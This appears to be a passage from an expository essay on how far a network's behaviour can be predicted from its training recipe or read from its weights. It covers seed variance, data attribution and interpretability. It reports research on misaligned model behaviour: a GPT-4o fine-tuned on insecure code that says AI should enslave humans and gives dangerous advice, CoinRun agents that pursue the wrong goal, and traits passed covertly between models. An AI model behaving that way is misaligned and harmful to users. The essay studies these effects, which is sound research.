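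A similar loss doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example x₁, x₂ and the correct output are all the same number. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its initial value, which depends on the random seed. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, while weights that start at −0.1 and 0.3 end at 0.3 and 0.7. The two trained models agree whenever x₁ = x₂, but for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the first outputs 0.7 and the second 0.3.

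The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training method is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs from ImageNet, the data set used for training, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

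The copies disagreed about individual photographs even where their average scores matched. Two copies typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. A larger classifier that had first learned from 300 million images did better, but its copies still disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet photographs. The seed affected only the last stage of that classifier's training.

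Language models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones from Pythia, a family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the models learned from the same collection of text, but the seed determined the initial weights and how the documents were grouped into batches.

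Average accuracy and the timing of learning were generally consistent across seeds. The models began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and improved most between steps 1,000 and 100,000. Changes during training in how well grammatical and other information could be read from the models' internal activity were also similar across seeds and sizes.

Individual answers varied much more. On multiple-choice questions, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5 between seeds. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. An observer who knows one model's accuracy can therefore forecast another seed's accuracy fairly well, but not which questions that seed will get right.

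Larger language models trained with different random seeds may agree more than smaller ones do. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike and then diverged, and only the larger ones became more alike again later in training. Agreement was highest for common words and for function words such as "the" and "of". However, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites a finding that language models can keep a recognisable trace of their seed.

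Other results suggest that accuracy is less stable than the PolyPythias runs indicate. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the initial weights changed. The amount of variation seems to depend on the test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average over many tasks varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, but the score on a grammar test varied by 1.6. The paper's new training method appeared to lower the grammar score by 0.3 points with one seed and raise it by 0.9 with another, so a researcher with a single run could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method.

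Two of the ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias model had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, although they differed from the other eight only in the random seed. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify these two runs from statistics of their weights, such as average size and spread, but they needed the statistics from at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to forecast final accuracy reliably.

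## Can the training recipe predict what a network will do in a particular case?

We can't tell from a forecast of average loss which questions a network will get right. For language models, the training objective helps somewhat. It rewards a model for predicting which text usually comes next, so we can expect the model to make mistakes when the correct answer is unusual text.

### Reasoning from the objective

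McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that this should happen even in tasks where probability ought not to matter. One such task is decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that each coded message has exactly one correct reading. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

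P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor would make no difference. But a network learns approximate values, which are rarely exactly zero, so it can choose a wrong answer that sounds natural over the correct one.

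In rot-13, the word "code" in the sentence "Well, if they don't code, so be it" becomes "pbqr", while "come" would be "pbzr". Suppose a model decoding "pbqr" gives "code" a fit of 0.9 and "come" a fit of 0.05, but expects "come" in this sentence with probability 0.2 and "code" with probability 0.002. The products are 0.0018 for "code" and 0.01 for "come", so the model writes "come". The same imprecision would have done no harm if "come" had been the correct word. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's answers should look as if it calculated the two factors, not that it does.

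To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. They encoded all three sets in rot-13 and asked GPT-4 to decode them. GPT-4 got 51% of the ordinary sentences right and 13% of the shuffled ones.

The argument also predicts which mistakes a model is likely to make. The researchers took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a similar but implausible one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", "otters" as "others", and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the more likely word more often than the correct one. So for a given sentence, an observer who has never seen the weights can name the most likely wrong answer but can't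 tell whether the model will give it.

How common a task is in training text can also help predict how well a network performs it. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. In a large collection of web text, McCoy and colleagues found about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so the gap for words probably isn't just due to reversed orders being harder.

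These forecasts use the training objective and rough statistics of the training text. They predict that one task will be harder than another, but not that GPT-4 will score 51% or 13%. The later journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports the same kinds of effects in five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3.

### Reasoning models and later tests

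OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a harder test because its training had a second objective. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more of a reward, to train o1 to solve problems by first writing out a chain of reasoning. This could have removed the effect, unless the earlier training on next words preserved it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1 did much better than older models on rare tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

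The effect can also persist when it no longer shows up in accuracy. When o1 formed a word from the first letters of other words, it was right 100% of the time, and with the second letters, a much rarer task, it was right 99.9% of the time. But it generated far more reasoning tokens when using the second letters. There was also no clear difference between sorting words in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order until the researchers used lists in which every word began with "i". On those lists, o1 did better in alphabetical order.

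*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o wrote "ranker zlmqwe", turning the first string into an English word. In one test with a shift of 12, it decoded 36% of natural messages and 20% of random ones.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested newer reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on related tasks. The researchers made famous puzzles trivial by changing a few characters of text. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13 they could, because each purple one could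 meet a yellow one and both would turn maroon. The models tended to do worse on the easy versions than on the originals. Every model did better when the researchers kept the easy logic but changed the story, for example from chameleons to football fans. This suggests that the models were partly repeating solutions to the familiar puzzles.

The evidence from language comprehension is more mixed. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compared nested sentences that had the same grammar but described either plausible or implausible events. Three models without extended reasoning did about equally well on both when the nesting was shallow, but at the deepest level they were over nine percentage points better on the plausible ones. Reasoning modes improved accuracy, though the written reasoning still showed shortcuts based on plausibility. On questions about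 an action's consequences, however, models did worse when the events were plausible, which is the opposite of what someone would predict if they simply expected models to do better on likely text.

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. A model from 2026 may decode short ciphers so reliably that accuracy no longer depends on probability. Researchers would then need to use harder messages or count reasoning tokens to test whether the effect persists.

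### Removing examples from the training data

The cipher forecasts rely on the general character of the training text. Data attribution is more exact. It predicts how a network's output for one input would change if particular training examples were missing. We could find out by removing those examples and retraining, but this takes too much computation to repeat for every group of examples that might matter.

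In 2022, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed making these predictions by simple addition. Their linear datamodel for one test photograph has the form

output ≈ b + Σ cᵢ

where b is a constant, each training example i has its own number cᵢ, and the sum covers only the examples included in training. To find these numbers, they trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers on random subsets of a standard collection of photographs. They recorded each classifier's output for the test photograph and fitted b and the cᵢ by regression. If the output measures how strongly the classifier favours the correct label, a large positive cᵢ marks an example that helps.

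A datamodel is based on experiments with similar networks. Because those networks were trained with different random seeds, the datamodel predicts what such networks will do on average, not what one specific network will do.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predict what a specific network would have done. They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, which makes training a deterministic function of its data. Each example i then gets a data weight vᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training. A data weight of 1 includes the example as usual, and 0 leaves it out. If F is the trained network's loss on one test example, then

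F(v) ≈ F(1, …, 1) + Σ (vᵢ − 1) × ∂F/∂vᵢ

The derivative ∂F/∂vᵢ measures how quickly the test loss changes as example i's weight vᵢ increases. Removing the example changes vᵢ from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the loss is minus the derivative.

A model with a single weight shows when this works. Suppose the model learns the average of fifty 4s and fifty 6s, so its trained weight is 5. The derivative of the average with respect to the data weight of a 4 is (4 − 5)/100, or −0.01. MAGIC's formula therefore predicts that removing one 4 will raise the average to 5.01, and the true value is 5.0101. The formula predicts 5.5 if we remove all the 4s, but the true value is 6. It is a straight-line approximation, so it becomes less accurate as we remove more data.

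In this example we can calculate the derivative on paper. For a neural network, MAGIC has to work backwards through the entire training run. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the network's weights would affect the final test loss, and how each example in the batch affected those weights. Combining the two gives the example's influence through that step, and adding up its influence over all steps gives the derivative.

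This calculation needs the network's weights at every training step, and storing them all would take too much space. According to *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for systems that learn by imitation, the software saves the state only at some steps and reconstructs the others by repeating the training from the most recent save. This works only if repeating the training gives the same result.

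Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the data and retraining. For a small image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the predictions put all the results in the right order. The best existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights that they trained further on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. Removing 20% of the data made the predictions less accurate.

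For each test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model once. That was 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the image classifier, but for a language model that takes months to train, attributing a single answer would take longer than the original training. The other methods need more computation for one test example, but the total hardly rises as the number of examples grows. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a method intended to make MAGIC's predictions for many test examples at once.

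Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training methods aren't smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which MAGIC builds on, modifies them so that they are. Another solution is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting network, but then MAGIC can't measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

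MAGIC requires the full training recipe, including the seed, and a completed training run. It predicts how the network's loss on an example would change from a starting value already measured by running the network. It can also support one kind of explanation, such as that the network would have done worse on a photograph without certain training examples. But it doesn't reveal the learned procedure by which the network recognises the photograph. The tests removed examples at random, so the method might be less accurate when the removed examples are closely related.

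### When the recipe allows two goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right end of every training level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents usually avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

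Someone who reads the training recipe can foresee that this might happen. "Go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not steer gradient descent toward the intended rule over the other. Similarly, in the earlier model with two weights, any pair of weights adding up to 1 fitted the training data perfectly.

It is harder to predict which rule an agent will learn. That depends on which one is easier for the network to represent and learn, and nobody had a way to calculate this from the recipe. Researchers had already described failures of this kind, and Langosco and colleagues designed the experiment to look for one, but they learned the outcome by moving the coin. They also found that placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made agents much more likely to go to it. This finding helps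 predict what agents will do in similar games, but it comes from experiments, not from the reward formula alone.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Jan Betley and colleagues published results in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that few researchers expected. They further trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code. In each example, the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. The examples contain nothing about politics, relationships or the future of humanity.

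The researchers then asked the new model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave users dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this sense, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions fixed in advance. This is a better estimate for a typical question because the eight were chosen to show the effect.

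*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It also describes two controls. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough to cause the change. Models trained on insecure code didn't become misaligned either if the code was presented as educational, for example because the user wanted it for a class on security. The assistant's code was just as insecure in this second control, and only the user's request differed, which suggests that the model learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

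Betley and colleagues came across the effect while studying something else. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. These raters knew the learning algorithm and could read a description of the training data, but they still didn't forecast the results correctly.

Several explanations followed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. This would explain why bad behaviour appears in unrelated areas, since the safety training covered them all. However, Betley and colleagues also tested a model trained to accept harmful requests, and it gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions than the insecure-code model did. Losing the habit of refusing therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause the broader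 misalignment.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed that general bad behaviour is easier to learn by gradient descent than bad behaviour limited to one subject. In their experiments with harmful medical advice, the general solution reached a lower loss for the same amount of change in the weights. To get a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. This explanation refers to a tendency of the learning algorithm, but they established that tendency by training and comparing networks. Other researchers have looked inside the networks for features linked to the misaligned answers, which requires the learned state.

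These all explain an effect that was already known. They have since helped researchers make forecasts, and researchers now expect training on other harmful advice to have similar effects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found such effects with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports, in models with as few as half a billion weights. But these forecasts rely on analogy with earlier experiments, and researchers can't use them to predict whether a particular model will answer a particular question badly, especially since most answers in the original experiment were normal.

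### A trait passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues trained one language model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. In the setup that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, a prompt gives the teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The student trains on these numbers, which never mention the trait. Yet when asked for its favourite animal, the student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In one of the original experiments, the share of the student's answers that named the owl rose from 12% to more than 60% after it trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to love owls.

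Nobody reading the numbers would expect them to transmit a trait. But Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that shows how one can pass from a teacher model to a student model through unrelated data when the two models start with identical weights.

Let w₀ be these starting weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step, Δ, that lowers some loss L, which could measure how rarely it names owls. The student then starts from w₀ and learns to imitate the teacher's output on an input x, which may have nothing to do with owls. Let ∇f be the list of derivatives of the network's output for x with respect to each weight, and let a dot between two lists mean multiplying them item by item and adding up the products. For a small Δ, the difference between the teacher's output and the student's is about

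∇f · Δ

With squared error as the imitation loss, the student's gradient step is therefore about

η × (∇f · Δ) × ∇f

where η is the step size. To see whether the student's step has anything in common with the teacher's, we take their product:

η × (∇f · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. The teacher's step follows the direction in which L falls fastest, so the student's step also lowers L unless the product is zero. This holds for any input x. The theorem assumes that teacher and student start with the same weights, that each takes a single, sufficiently small gradient step, and that the student uses a standard imitation loss such as squared error.

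A network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose w₁ represents the trait, the teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1), and training moves the teacher's weights to (1.1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the teacher now outputs 2.1 and the student 2. One training step toward the teacher's output, with a step size of 0.5, adds 0.05 to both of the student's weights. Its trait weight rises from 1 to 1.05 even though it never trained on the trait.

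If the student starts at (0.9, 1.4) instead, its output for the same input is 2.3. This is too high, so it subtracts 0.1 from both weights. Its trait weight falls to 0.8, which is further from the teacher's. The teacher, the input and the learning algorithm are the same in both cases.

Cloud and colleagues tested this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave the networks a few extra outputs that had nothing to do with the digits, and trained one network, the teacher, on the digits alone. A second network, the student, learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of the digits in the test set if it had started with the same weights as the teacher, but not if it had started with different ones.

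The results from language models mostly fit this pattern. Traits generally didn't pass between different kinds of model, but they did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share their initial weights. The theorem doesn't fully cover these experiments, because the students took many gradient steps and trained on samples of text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. It also assumes the teacher has taken a gradient step, which isn't true of a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt.

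The theorem supports forecasts about new pairs of networks, though it didn't forecast the experiments that appeared in the same paper. An observer who knows the learning algorithm and knows that teacher and student share their starting weights can expect some of the teacher's traits to pass to the student, even if nobody has read either network's weights. The forecast depends on a relation between the two learned states, not on their contents. The observer has to train and test the student to find out how strongly the trait will pass, or whether the student will name an owl in answer to a particular question.

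*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning in language models comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a network's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. If the argument is right, predicting whether one language model will pick up another's traits requires knowing the fine-tuning method as well as the models' shared starting weights.

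## Can the learned state be read, and is its size the only obstacle?

Anyone who has a network's weights can print them out. At one number per second, a person would need about 2,200 years to read the 70 billion weights of a model the size of Chinchilla, so nobody can read all of a large learned state. But size can't be the only obstacle. A person could read one network's 432 weights in about seven minutes, yet researchers still cannot fully explain how that network works, despite substantial effort.

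So a person can read every weight in a network without knowing the procedure it has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a strange reversal of ordinary science. Researchers can change any weight and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet they still have to study the network by observation and experiment, as naturalists would. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability depends on the unproven conjecture that people can understand how networks handle new inputs.

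### A chip with every transistor known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data about a system's parts would lead researchers to understand it. They chose a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed its silicon under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation based on this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. Jonas and Kording simulated the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the recordings with standard methods from neuroscience.

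They knew what a good answer would look like, because engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds numbers is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

In one experiment, researchers removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors perform small steps, such as adding two digits, that only some of the games happened to need at that point, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

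The other methods also found real patterns, but their results would not have led a researcher to the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions that the chip runs on. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, though the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. A statistical test of which regions influence which others found some true connections but missed an obvious one in Pitfall. When Jonas and Kording summarised all the activity as six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

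The experiment was limited because starting three games uses only part of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The analyses also covered only the processor, not the instructions stored in memory, which make one game different from another. So the study is good evidence against these methods, applied in this way, but it doesn't show that better ones would fail. However, engineers designed this chip in parts that people can understand, and gradient descent isn't designed to produce such parts.

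### A network that learned to add

Researchers have had more success with a network trained on modular addition. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quickly became almost perfect on those too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

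By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

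cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest possible. The network never has to divide by 113, because going round the circle has the same effect.

With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, barely less than the correct one. The network avoids this problem by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2.

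The researchers first noticed that the weights and the units' responses followed regular waves. A formula with only five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million output scores. Most of the 512 units in its middle layer also closely followed a simple formula with a single value of k. As a final check, the researchers found that removing any of the five waves from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five cut its loss by 70%.

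The training code contains no sines or cosines, and neither 14 nor 35 appears in it. An observer who knows the learned procedure can predict which changes to the network will ruin its answers and which will improve them, and can explain why it succeeds on pairs that weren't in its training data, since the identities hold for all numbers.

Nanda and colleagues also used the procedure to explain the sudden improvement, by measuring how well the network would have done with only the five waves at earlier stages of training. This measure began to improve well before the network's answers to new pairs did. The general method had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, and the jump came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. Weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking all the weights, seems to drive this process, and the networks did not grok without it or something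 similar. But the researchers took the five values of k from the finished network, so they could not have made this measurement during training. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such jumps will happen.

They describe the network as fully reverse engineered, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out a gap. The 2023 analysis described what enters and leaves the middle layer without explaining how that layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues explained this step in related networks that use a different method, nicknamed "pizza". These networks average the two points on the circle, and their score for each k is roughly

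|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The middle layer has to double the angle of the averaged point. Yip and colleagues show that it does this much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with each unit supplying one rectangle. They found the same pattern in another 150 networks.

The extra factor in the score lets us predict when a wave will contribute little. One of these networks works with remainders after division by 59 and has a wave with k = 12. If the two numbers differ by 27, as in 1 + 28, the factor for that wave is only 0.027, so it contributes almost nothing to the answer. The network has to rely on its other waves, and Yip and colleagues found additional ones, at twice the main frequencies, that compensate for this weakness. An observer who knew only that the network adds correctly would have no reason to pick out pairs that differ by 27.

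Both kinds of network learn the same task by gradient descent, but the method they learn depends on details of the architecture, such as whether the network can vary its attention to each number. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise cites work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how the waves emerge from random starting weights in two-layer networks. If the theory is right, theorists can derive part of this learned procedure from the training recipe, but they knew what to derive because others had already found it in the weights.

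### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

It is easy to come up with a plausible explanation of a network, so researchers need a way to test how much it explains. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then counting the operations the proof requires. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a bound close to that accuracy with far fewer operations.

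Researchers trained 151 small transformers, differing only in the random seed, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All of them learned much the same procedure. The network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest usually gets most of the attention.

| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Operations |
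|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Divide the network into three paths and check simplified inputs | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of a number | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The shorter proofs use more knowledge of the procedure but guarantee less, because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. When the relevant weights fitted the simple description more closely, proofs of similar length gave better guarantees. The researchers could not find a way to check the copying step with little computation, apparently because they didn't know how the weights carry it out.

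Small errors are a serious problem for this approach. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors, each of size 0.1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. If they are independent, their total will typically be about 1 in either direction. But someone who can't show that they partly cancel has to allow for a total of 10. In one of the attempted proofs, such worst-case assumptions left no useful guarantee. Gross and colleagues suspect that when errors in a network do cancel, there is often no short explanation of why.

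A short proof is a useful test of understanding but doesn't guarantee it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is more compact than the original document but no easier to understand.

### Small networks that remain unexplained

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. Most have no full explanation. The networks that ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses in detail take a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

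The smallest of these reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has 10 weights. ARC's explanation led to an idealised version with weights of 1 and −1. After reading both numbers, its two inner units hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

where ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For the numbers 3 and 5 the units hold 2 and 0, which tells the network that the smaller number came first. The trained network does almost the same thing, but some of its coefficients match only to about one part in 2,000. From this small mismatch, ARC calculated that it should make one mistake in about 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by testing the network would have taken tens of thousands of random lists.

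ARC's demanding standard for full understanding requires an explanation to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, using only about as many coincidences as training had to create. ARC measures these coincidences in bits, and checking whether a weight is positive or negative counts as one bit. The explanation of the 10-weight network uses about 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about that many.

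The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights. A larger one, with 432 weights, reads ten numbers, has 16 inner units and gives the right position 95.3% of the time. Each unit can be on or off at each of the ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 combinations, so nobody can check them one by one as ARC did for the smallest network.

ARC looked instead for units with a recognisable function. One unit tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent number, and some others compute the largest number with one of the earlier numbers left out. These quantities are useful because the answer is the largest number that remains when the overall largest is left out. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that scores 99%, but that doesn't show that the trained network uses the same procedure. The idea accounts for only five of the trained network's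 16 units. Most of the others have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched them to anything in the hand-built network.

Other researchers may find ARC's standard too strict. Someone who knows the function of five units understands something about the network, and nobody has calculated how many coincidences the explanation of modular addition relies on. But ARC also sets an easier target: estimating the network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as random tests would with the same amount of computation. It would consider even this a major breakthrough for the 432-weight network. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described such networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

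### Proving things about a network that hides nothing

Some questions about a network are hard to answer even for someone who knows what every unit is for. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range can make a ReLU network's output meet a given condition. No known method solves every NP-complete problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

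A small construction shows why. Take a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this condition, add the term

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃))

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Inputs such as 0.5 would spoil this, so for each variable x also add

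ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when x is 0 or 1. With m conditions and n variables, the network's output can reach m + n/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could quickly check whether the output ever reaches that value could solve every puzzle of this type.

We built this network and can say what each unit does. Yet answering the question about all possible inputs becomes infeasible in the worst case as the number of variables grows. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions.

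### Tracing answers in a large language model

Researchers usually try to explain a large language model's answers one at a time. In 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single units in such a model are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for some of the model's layers, with many more units but only a few active at a time. These new units, called features, more often respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas.

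For a given prompt, the software calculates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer. It discards the weak connections and draws the rest as a graph, which a researcher has to interpret. Since the graph describes the replacement, the researcher then suppresses or strengthens those features in the original model and checks whether the answer changes as expected.

The researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model's output was "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers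 also correctly predicted a particular output from partial knowledge of the learned procedure.

Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even these graphs leave out part of the calculation. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it can't explain why the model attends to those words. Each graph also applies to only one prompt, so researchers need further experiments to learn whether the model answers similar questions in the same way.

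People can sometimes learn from a network's state without a full description of it. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not know. They searched for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if another network could learn from example positions that showed it and it seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

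Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in other positions, and attempted new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Four players are too few to show how much others would gain, but the result suggests that people can learn some of what AlphaZero learned, though these players did so from examples and not from a written rule.

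### Full explanation or partial use

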